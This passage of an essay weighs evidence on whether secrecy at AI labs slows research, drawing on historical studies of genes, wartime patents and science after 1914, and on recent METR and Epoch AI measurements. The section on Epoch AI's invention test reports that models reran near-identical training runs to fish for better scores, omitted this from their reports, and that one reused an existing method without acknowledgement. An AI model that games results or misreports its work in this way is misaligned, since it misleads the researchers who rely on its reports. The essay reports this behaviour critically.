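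A company can assign employees to the next step, so it has less need for volunteers from other projects. The model implies that openness helps most when readers are free to change what they work on. If the same applies to AI, a published method will do less good when most of the people who could build on it work at labs where product research already fills their time.

### Celera's head start on the human genome

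In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the human genome, which means working out the order of the chemical units in human DNA. It was competing with the Human Genome Project, a public effort that posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera published an incomplete draft in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. By 2003 the public project had sequenced all the genes in Celera's draft again.

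While only Celera had sequenced a gene, anyone who wanted to use it had to accept the company's terms. Academics could study the data for free if they didn't pass it on or use it commercially. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Anyone who developed a product also had to negotiate a licence. Customers paid even though they knew the data would be free within two years.

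Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, tracked research on 27,882 genes, of which Celera had held 1,682. By 2009, Celera genes had been the subject of an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests used 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

This comparison exaggerates the harm, because the public project had targeted medically important genes first and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also compared each gene's record before and after it became free. While Celera held a gene, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it each year, a difference equal to about 45% of the average for all genes. They were also less likely to know of any link between the gene and a disease or other trait. Across all the comparisons, Williams estimates that Celera's control reduced later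 research and products by roughly 20% to 30%.

The most convincing test uses only Celera's genes. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene didn't predict which year it would be freed. Scientists were soon publishing about equally often on both groups, but even years later they knew less about the genes freed in 2003. The results are consistent with the idea that each extra year of restriction permanently sets knowledge back by one year. This is plausible but not proven, because the gap was statistically clear only in some years.

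If AI research works the same way, time lost to an embargo is not made up later, even after everyone can read the paper. The gap between the genes Celera had restricted and other genes didn't keep widening, as it would have if each delay had caused further ones. But Celera restricted each gene only once, so a long chain of embargoed results could behave differently.

### Why companies didn't simply buy a licence

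In theory, Celera's terms needn't have blocked any worthwhile product, since a drug company and Celera could always have agreed to split the profit. Williams suggests two reasons why such deals may have failed. Celera couldn't know what it would cost another company to develop a test, so it might have asked for too much. Many companies also negotiate only after they have done the research, when they have already spent their money and are in a weak bargaining position.

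Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs $10 million to develop and will then earn $15 million. The project is worth doing, and before starting, the developer can refuse any deal that would leave it with less than $10 million. Once it has spent the $10 million, it is better off accepting $7 million than nothing. A cautious company that foresees this won't start. According to figures that Williams cites, companies in chemicals and pharmaceuticals agreed only 23% of their licences in advance.

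An AI lab would find it even harder to license a secret training method. A buyer can't judge what the method is worth without learning what it is, and would still know it if the talks failed.

The loss of 20% to 30% is relative to a world in which Celera did the same work but gave the data away. Without the prospect of selling data, the company might never have started. The public project aimed to finish in 2005 but moved its target to 2003 after Celera began competing with it. Celera may therefore have sped up genetic research overall, even though its restrictions slowed work on the genes it held.

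### Why gene patents had no such effect

Sampat and Williams (2019) reached a very different result in a later study of gene patents, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, patents had no substantial effect on later research or commercial investment.

Part of the difference may come from how much scientists could still see under each restriction. A patent application normally discloses the gene's sequence, whether or not the patent is granted. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a legal right to stop others from using a sequence that anyone can already read. Scientists may use a patented gene anyway, because they don't know about the patent or don't expect to be sued. Celera's customers, by contrast, had to agree to its terms before they could see the data.

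Together, the two studies suggest that patents harm later research much less than control over access does. Secrecy at an AI lab restricts access more than Celera's terms did, since outsiders can't see the method under any terms. Neither study estimates the effect of such secrecy.

### Inventions that the government kept secret

The United States tried something closer to full secrecy during the Second World War. From July 1940 the Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and it withheld the patent for as long as the order lasted. An inventor who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, go to prison for two years. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on November 30, 1945.

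*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for a long time. It attributes this to the absence of follow-on inventions that would have appeared during the war and led to others. Companies that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other technologies, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, 15 years after the orders ended. Some stopped patenting for a time.

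Companies may have changed subjects because they couldn't profit from their inventions, rather than because they couldn't disclose them. A secrecy order also took away the patent, and evidence from DuPont suggests that companies couldn't sell the secret inventions while the order lasted. Large companies, and those already doing research for the war effort, changed direction less. An AI lab that keeps a training method secret can still use it in a product, so the lab has no such reason to abandon the subject. Its researchers are more like the wartime companies, because they lose public credit for their work. They may well move to subjects they can publish on, and the wartime record suggests that they might not return when the rule changes.

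The policy seems to have kept the inventions secret. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared elsewhere until after the war. But this is weak evidence that nobody else came up with the same inventions, because the Patent Office could have silenced a second inventor too. AI labs can't silence a competitor that finds the same method independently.

### The split in science after 1914

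The First World War interrupted contact between scientists in the Allied countries and those in the Central Powers, led by Germany. Journals were slow to reach the other side, and the two sides stopped holding conferences together. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. Each side lost access to important work, since Germans had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war.

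In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied how World War I affected science, using records of university scientists around the world and papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. Scientists' citations to recent work from the other side fell by about 85% relative to citations to work from their own countries. Citations to the other side's prewar papers didn't fall in the same way, so scientists apparently didn't know about the newer research, rather than refusing to cite their enemies.

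American biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from the other side in World War I, while American biologists had relied more on research from home. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated research and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the most-cited 3%.

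This last result suggests that a lab such as Google DeepMind could do much of the possible harm by withholding a few outstanding papers, even if it still publishes hundreds a year.

A war can reduce research in many other ways. The results held up when Iaria and colleagues allowed for changes that affected a whole side in the war or a whole field, and when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons. They also used more than 6,500 obituaries to check that scientists who relied on foreign work had not died in unusual numbers. Scientists lost journals, conferences and cooperation at the same time, so it is harder to say which mattered most. AI researchers at rival labs still meet and change jobs, so a ban on papers alone should do less damage.

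Judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides' research also became less alike after 1914. Isolated groups can explore more widely because they don't copy each other, which is the possible benefit of secrecy in Zollman's simulations. But the most isolated scientists introduced fewer new concepts, so any benefit of isolation doesn't seem to have outweighed the harm.

### When sharing narrows the search

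The mouse study found that openness increased the amount and variety of research. In Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, immediate sharing led to better solutions but made participants try fewer approaches.

The two results can both be right because people were sharing different things. Everyone in the contest was trying to improve the same algorithm and beat the same score, so a participant who saw a good partial solution could reasonably drop a different idea and improve on that solution instead. An engineered mouse, by contrast, is a tool for studying many questions, so a cancer researcher and a heart specialist can use the same kind of mouse without copying each other's ideas.

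Much of AI research looks like the contest, with many groups trying to raise their scores on the same benchmarks. The work that followed DeepSeek's R1 came quickly but stayed mostly within mathematics and coding. Other AI releases are more like the mice. PyTorch isn't tied to one kind of neural network, and researchers can use open weights to study how a model works internally as well as to build a better chatbot. Releasing a general tool should therefore add more variety to research than releasing a recipe for a higher score.

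### Five years and permission to fail

*Incentives and Creativity*, a 2011 paper by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compares two ways of funding biologists. It provides the best evidence on whether short deadlines discourage exploration, which the studies of openness can't show.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists for five years at a time and lets them choose and change their projects. Its first review is fairly lenient, and a scientist who fails a review gets about two more years of money to wind down the laboratory. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for one project, usually for three to five years, and can end abruptly if the agency doesn't renew it.

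Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to those in the second group who most resembled the HHMI scientists before the appointments, then measured how each group's work changed.

The HHMI appointments increased the number of papers by about 39% and the number in the top 1% by citations by about 96%. The scientists also moved into newer subjects, and their work became more varied. They had more failures too, with about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment.

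The growing share of outstanding papers and the move to new subjects are better evidence than the 35% rise in failures that the HHMI appointments changed how the scientists worked. Azoulay and his colleagues see the failures as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. If HHMI had just picked people whose careers were about to take off, one might expect more successes and fewer failures. But the scientists published 39% more papers overall, which would have raised the number of failures by about as much anyway.

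The study's main weakness is that an HHMI appointment gives scientists more time, freedom, money and prestige all at once, and prestige alone can attract citations. HHMI's committees may also have seen promise that didn't show in the prizes and publication records. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of a longer deadline.

The comparison separates these benefits from openness, because scientists in both groups could publish freely. An AI lab that lifted its publication restrictions but still judged researchers every six months would lack whatever produced the benefits. A secretive lab could still give some of its staff five years and the freedom to fail. The evidence covers only people who had already done excellent work, so it doesn't show that a lab should give everyone such terms.

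### What each case resembles in AI

The studies differ in what outsiders couldn't get, so each has a different equivalent in AI:

| Case | What outsiders lacked | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cre-lox mice before 1998 | Easy access to a tool that papers had described | GPT-3, with a detailed paper and private weights |
| Celera's genes | The right to share the data or use it commercially without a licence | Open weights with a restrictive licence |
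| Patented genes | Only legal permission | The Transformer, which Google published and partly patented |
| Wartime inventions | Any knowledge of the invention | A secret training method |
| Enemy science after 1914 | Recent papers and contact with colleagues | A group of leading labs that stops publishing |

The most precise estimates come from the mouse and gene studies, where outsiders knew what they lacked access to. The secrecy that most worries AI researchers more closely resembles the cases in the last two rows, which happened in wartime, when much else was changing.

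Three of the studies report effects of around 30%, but this isn't a general estimate of the harm from secrecy, because the studies measure different things. The mouse and gene studies measure research on a particular mouse or gene, and scientists who couldn't use one could study another. The study of American biochemists measures everything they published, so the same percentage is a much larger loss. A lab that withholds one method among many probably causes the smaller kind of loss. If all the leading labs stopped publishing, the losses could be closer to those after 1914.

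### Computing power, speed and patents

Newcomers did most of the additional research on the mice and brought much of its new variety. A biologist who received a free mouse could usually start work with an ordinary laboratory and grant. An AI method that only a few companies have the chips to test would probably lead to less follow-up research, and of fewer kinds.

The need for chips also makes the lesson from HHMI harder to apply to AI. Five years of secure funding is generous in biology, where the cost of a convincing experiment changes fairly slowly. In AI, the test that convinces sceptics may need several times more computing power by the end of a five-year grant than at the start. A long appointment at an AI lab would have to include a growing allowance of chips for the researcher to keep testing ideas properly.

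AI also moves faster than genetics, so a restriction of two years, the longest Celera imposed, could cover most of a training method's useful life. But competitors can also find the method themselves sooner, as DeepSeek did four months after OpenAI announced o1. None of the studies measures the resources spent on such duplicated work.

Patents make the biggest difference to how much a company can afford to share. DuPont and Celera could charge for what they had disclosed because they had patents or contracts. AI companies usually have neither to protect a published method. If a government required them to publish, they would lose far more than DuPont did when it let academics use its mice for free and kept its commercial customers.

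Williams mentions that the public could pay a company like Celera a lump sum and make its data free. The company would still have a reason to do the work, and everyone else could build on it. A government or charity could in principle buy training methods from AI labs and publish them. But the buyer would have to set a price before anyone outside the lab had tried to build on the method, when the method's value to later research would be mostly a guess.

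## How much AI labs still publish, and whether progress has slowed

Economists could count the papers that cited DuPont's mice after the mice became free, but nobody outside an AI lab has a list of the papers it has held back. The available statistics cover published papers and what companies disclose about their models, so they give only a rough idea of what other researchers have lost.

### Counts of papers

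*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged funding from a company rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the decline came before the race that led Google to restrict its papers. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large companies may have been moving their work to their own channels.

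From 2018 to 2022, 12% of company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. A company could therefore withhold a small fraction of its papers and still deprive other researchers of much of the work they would have used.

The count has large gaps. It includes only papers that name a company as a funder, and a company's own employees often don't list their employer as one. It also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database didn't cover it. The Transformer paper appeared at NeurIPS and names no funder, so the 2017 figures would be the same if Google had kept the Transformer secret.

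John Ioannidis's study of highly valued AI companies identifies those that never published, so it can't show whether companies that used to publish have stopped. A more useful count would follow the same labs from before 2023 to the present and compare their most influential papers from each year. But citations take years to build up, so the results for 2024 and 2025 would be incomplete.

### What companies disclose about their models

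The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, including training data, risks and economic impact. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

Some of this drop comes from changes to the index. The researchers revised their criteria for 2025 and added four companies, all of which ranked in the bottom half. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. If Alibaba and DeepSeek each scored about 35, typical of the middle group, then the remaining nine companies averaged about 47, and the four additions account for roughly 7 of the 18 lost points.

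The drops at individual companies are harder to dismiss, although the new criteria may partly explain those too. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Meta had explained in detail how it trained the first Llama models, but released no technical report for Llama 4. Of the six companies the index has covered every year, Meta and OpenAI initially ranked first and second and now rank last and second to last.

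The index gives points for some disclosures that don't help anyone train a better model, such as a company's energy use. DeepSeek scored in the bottom half even though its papers gave other labs GRPO and a working method for training a reasoning model. The index is therefore better evidence of what regulators and customers can find out about a company than of how much other researchers can build on its work.

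*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports that companies produced over 90% of the notable models released in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems.

The same chapter includes an example of secrecy distorting a statistic. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the frontier labs have stopped reporting theirs. The amount of computation used in training, which outsiders can estimate, has kept rising.

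According to the AI Index, China had 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 41 of the 100 most-cited of 2024. The increase could reflect American labs holding back some of their best work, Chinese research getting better, or both.

### Models have improved faster since the labs closed

If secrecy were starving AI research of ideas, one might expect progress to have slowed. The best-known measure of progress has sped up instead.

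METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It gives the model more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and finds out how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would have a one-third chance of completing a four-hour task and a one-fifth chance of completing an eight-hour task. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster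 than people on the tasks they complete.

When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it noted that the horizon in its original data had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The trend was smooth, with no visible slowdown in 2023, when Google and OpenAI became much more secretive. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At the old rate, it would have grown to only about seven hours in those twenty months.

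Statisticians have found problems with the measure, but these don't account for the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes was hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes, so a model's measured time horizon could rise from two minutes to 30 without the model improving much. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this can't explain their rapid progress since then.

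The rate of growth is also more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model with an estimated horizon of 27 hours could have a true horizon between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

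### Acceleration at a lab that withholds its methods

Anthropic generally doesn't publish its research on making models more capable, yet some of the clearest evidence that progress has sped up comes from the company. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

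This estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
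| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

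Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already secretive in March 2024, so METR's estimate compares two periods of secrecy and can't show what happened when labs stopped publishing. It does show that a lab can speed up considerably without sharing its methods.

Outsiders would have had trouble detecting this acceleration on their own, because secrecy makes even fast progress harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That argument fails once the unreleased models are counted. Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) hid more of the evidence.

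### More chips and help from AI

Other changes since 2022, most obviously the growth in computing power, could have outweighed any harm from secrecy. The AI Index reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which compounds to about 36-fold over three years.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

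If AI assistance really doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from using more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If chips and labour matter equally and the number of chips doesn't change, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gives a range of about four to nine times, and thinks the true figure may now be nearer ten because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

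Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR (2026) published a more cautious analysis in July, based on Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula implies about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of eight). This assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that AI didn't speed up the rest of the job.

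Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and those chips speed up research too. Tadepalli uses this formula:

progress in methods ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × computing power for experiments⁰·⁴⁵

To double its rate of progress, a lab needs about 3.5 times as much labour if its number of chips stays the same, but only twice as much if it also doubles its chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half in the second case. This is an inference from what Anthropic had reason to do, since outsiders don't know how many chips its experiments use.

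If Tadepalli is right, a lab that moves chips from experiments to a flagship model gives up one of the main sources of its progress, whereas if METR is right, AI assistance can make up for more of the shortage of chips for experiments. On either account, Anthropic sped up because it put more into research, and it might have gone faster if it could also have read its rivals' best papers.

### Secrets that don't stay secret

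Secrecy may also have done limited harm so far because labs learn each other's methods anyway. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and in Zeki's data 60% of the people who left DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. A lab's unpublished method can also become public when a competitor publishes something similar, as DeepSeek did with R1.

The leading labs' scores fit this explanation, because three companies that withhold their best methods had reached nearly the same level by October 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

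The labs could also have reached it independently, since they had similar goals and very large budgets. In that case, each may have paid for many of the same experiments, including ones that failed. Benchmark scores don't show how much work was duplicated, even though avoiding duplication is one of the main benefits of publication.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models did six to seven months earlier. In the dispute over cryptography research, estimates of how far Chinese models in general trail American ones ranged from 90 days to about a year. These estimates are a rough guide to the overall gap between open and closed models, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

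A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. If the cybersecurity gap of about six and a half months also applied to METR's tasks, the best closed model could handle tasks about 3.5 times as long as the best open one could. The true gap is probably wider, because the labs have stronger unreleased models.

A short gap also doesn't prove that outsiders have learned the closed labs' methods. A developer can use distillation to copy much of a closed model's ability without learning how the original lab produced it. That developer can keep following the leader but has less to build on when looking for something new.

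Some developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases the training data and code of its OLMo models. The AI Index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. But on the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics contest, OLMo 3 scored 78.1%, while the other models in the comparison scored between 91% and 96%. An open project can therefore get fairly close to the frontier with a much smaller model, even though the leading labs share so little.

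### Fast progress where a computer can check the answer

Most of the measured acceleration is in work with clear right answers. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs have targeted these subjects, and a computer can check the answers automatically, which makes reinforcement learning much easier to use.

Models did worse when METR gave them tasks that depended on judgement. In one, they designed new tests for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing a new research direction is difficult in the same way, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

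The gap between benchmarks and everyday research also seems large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result.

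AI can do more than refine old ideas. The theorems OpenAI released in October included new results that mathematicians were building on within days. But a computer can check a proof, and there is no similar way to check whether an unusual kind of neural network will be worth ten years of work.

Much of the acceleration may also come from one earlier breakthrough. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and labs have been extending its use since OpenAI announced o1 in 2024. A field can improve quickly for several years by developing one good idea, even if researchers have stopped looking for new ones.

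### Epoch AI's test of invention

Epoch AI tested whether AI could take over some of this search for new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the models' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models had never seen the SDPO paper and couldn't use the internet.

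Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, enough to run eight GPUs for about 16 days. The versions of the Transformer listed in Google's paper needed roughly as many hours on much slower chips. This was little compute by the standards of a frontier lab, but people have made a breakthrough with less.

On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods the model had access to. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

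Both models then made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A human researcher would have to check all such work carefully, which reduces the time the models save.

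Knowing about SDPO helped the models, but not enough for them to fully reproduce it. Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 still fell short of the original result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Similarly, the companies that licensed Bell's transistor needed a nine-day course as well as the patents. Publishing a method may therefore help AI agents less than one might hope, unless the lab also releases code and practical details.

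The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Epoch AI chose a human technique that it knew had worked. Many human teams with the same chips and assignment would also have failed. The results are early and cover one technique, and the models improve every few months. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a lab can cut back its exploratory staff now and leave the work to agents. AI can speed up research a great deal, as it seems to have done at Anthropic, while people still supply most of the new ideas.

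### Was AI research already becoming narrower?

Research can speed up while covering fewer subjects, and some people blame large companies for narrowing AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas provide only modest support for that claim. They found that company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2% more often than papers with other funding did. Company-funded papers also tended to cite newer work. This could mean that companies were mostly refining the latest results, or just that they worked in the fastest-moving parts of the field.

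Companies don't seem to have strongly favoured particular branches of AI when funding research. Language research made up 31% of the company-funded papers and about 28% of all papers at the ten conferences. Computer vision made up about 27% of both. These categories are broad, though, and could hide a narrower focus, for example if nearly everyone in both branches had switched to the Transformer.

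These data end in 2022, so secrecy after ChatGPT's release can't have caused the patterns in them. If AI research has narrowed since then, publication rules are only one possible reason. Deadlines, the appeal of one very successful method, and reliance on AI tools for ideas could also have narrowed it.

### Which claims of a slowdown survive

AI progress has not slowed since labs stopped publishing. METR's time horizons have grown faster, and so have the programming and mathematics scores that Epoch AI tracks.

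Progress may still have been faster if labs had kept publishing. The time horizon now grows about 1.9 times as fast as in METR's original trend, which mostly covers years when the labs were more open. If secrecy slows progress by a quarter, about the reduction Williams estimated in later research on Celera's genes, then more chips, AI assistance and other changes must have raised the pace to about 2.6 times the original trend. That is plausible, given how much computing power has grown. But the same figures are also consistent with secrecy having caused no slowdown, so they can't show whether it did.

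There is better evidence that outsiders now learn less about how the leading models work. For many practical purposes, though, this seems to have set them back by months rather than years so far, because open-weight models have stayed fairly close behind. The delay could grow if DeepSeek and the few other companies releasing these models stop doing so.

No statistic measures whether labs have become less willing to try unfashionable ideas, as Tworek claims. If they have, capability scores wouldn't show the damage for some time, because today's models rely on exploratory research from years ago. The same delay makes it too early to tell whether labs are producing fewer breakthroughs as important as the Transformer. If an equally important idea from 2024 took as long as the Transformer did to lead to something like ChatGPT, its importance might not be obvious until 2029 or 2030.
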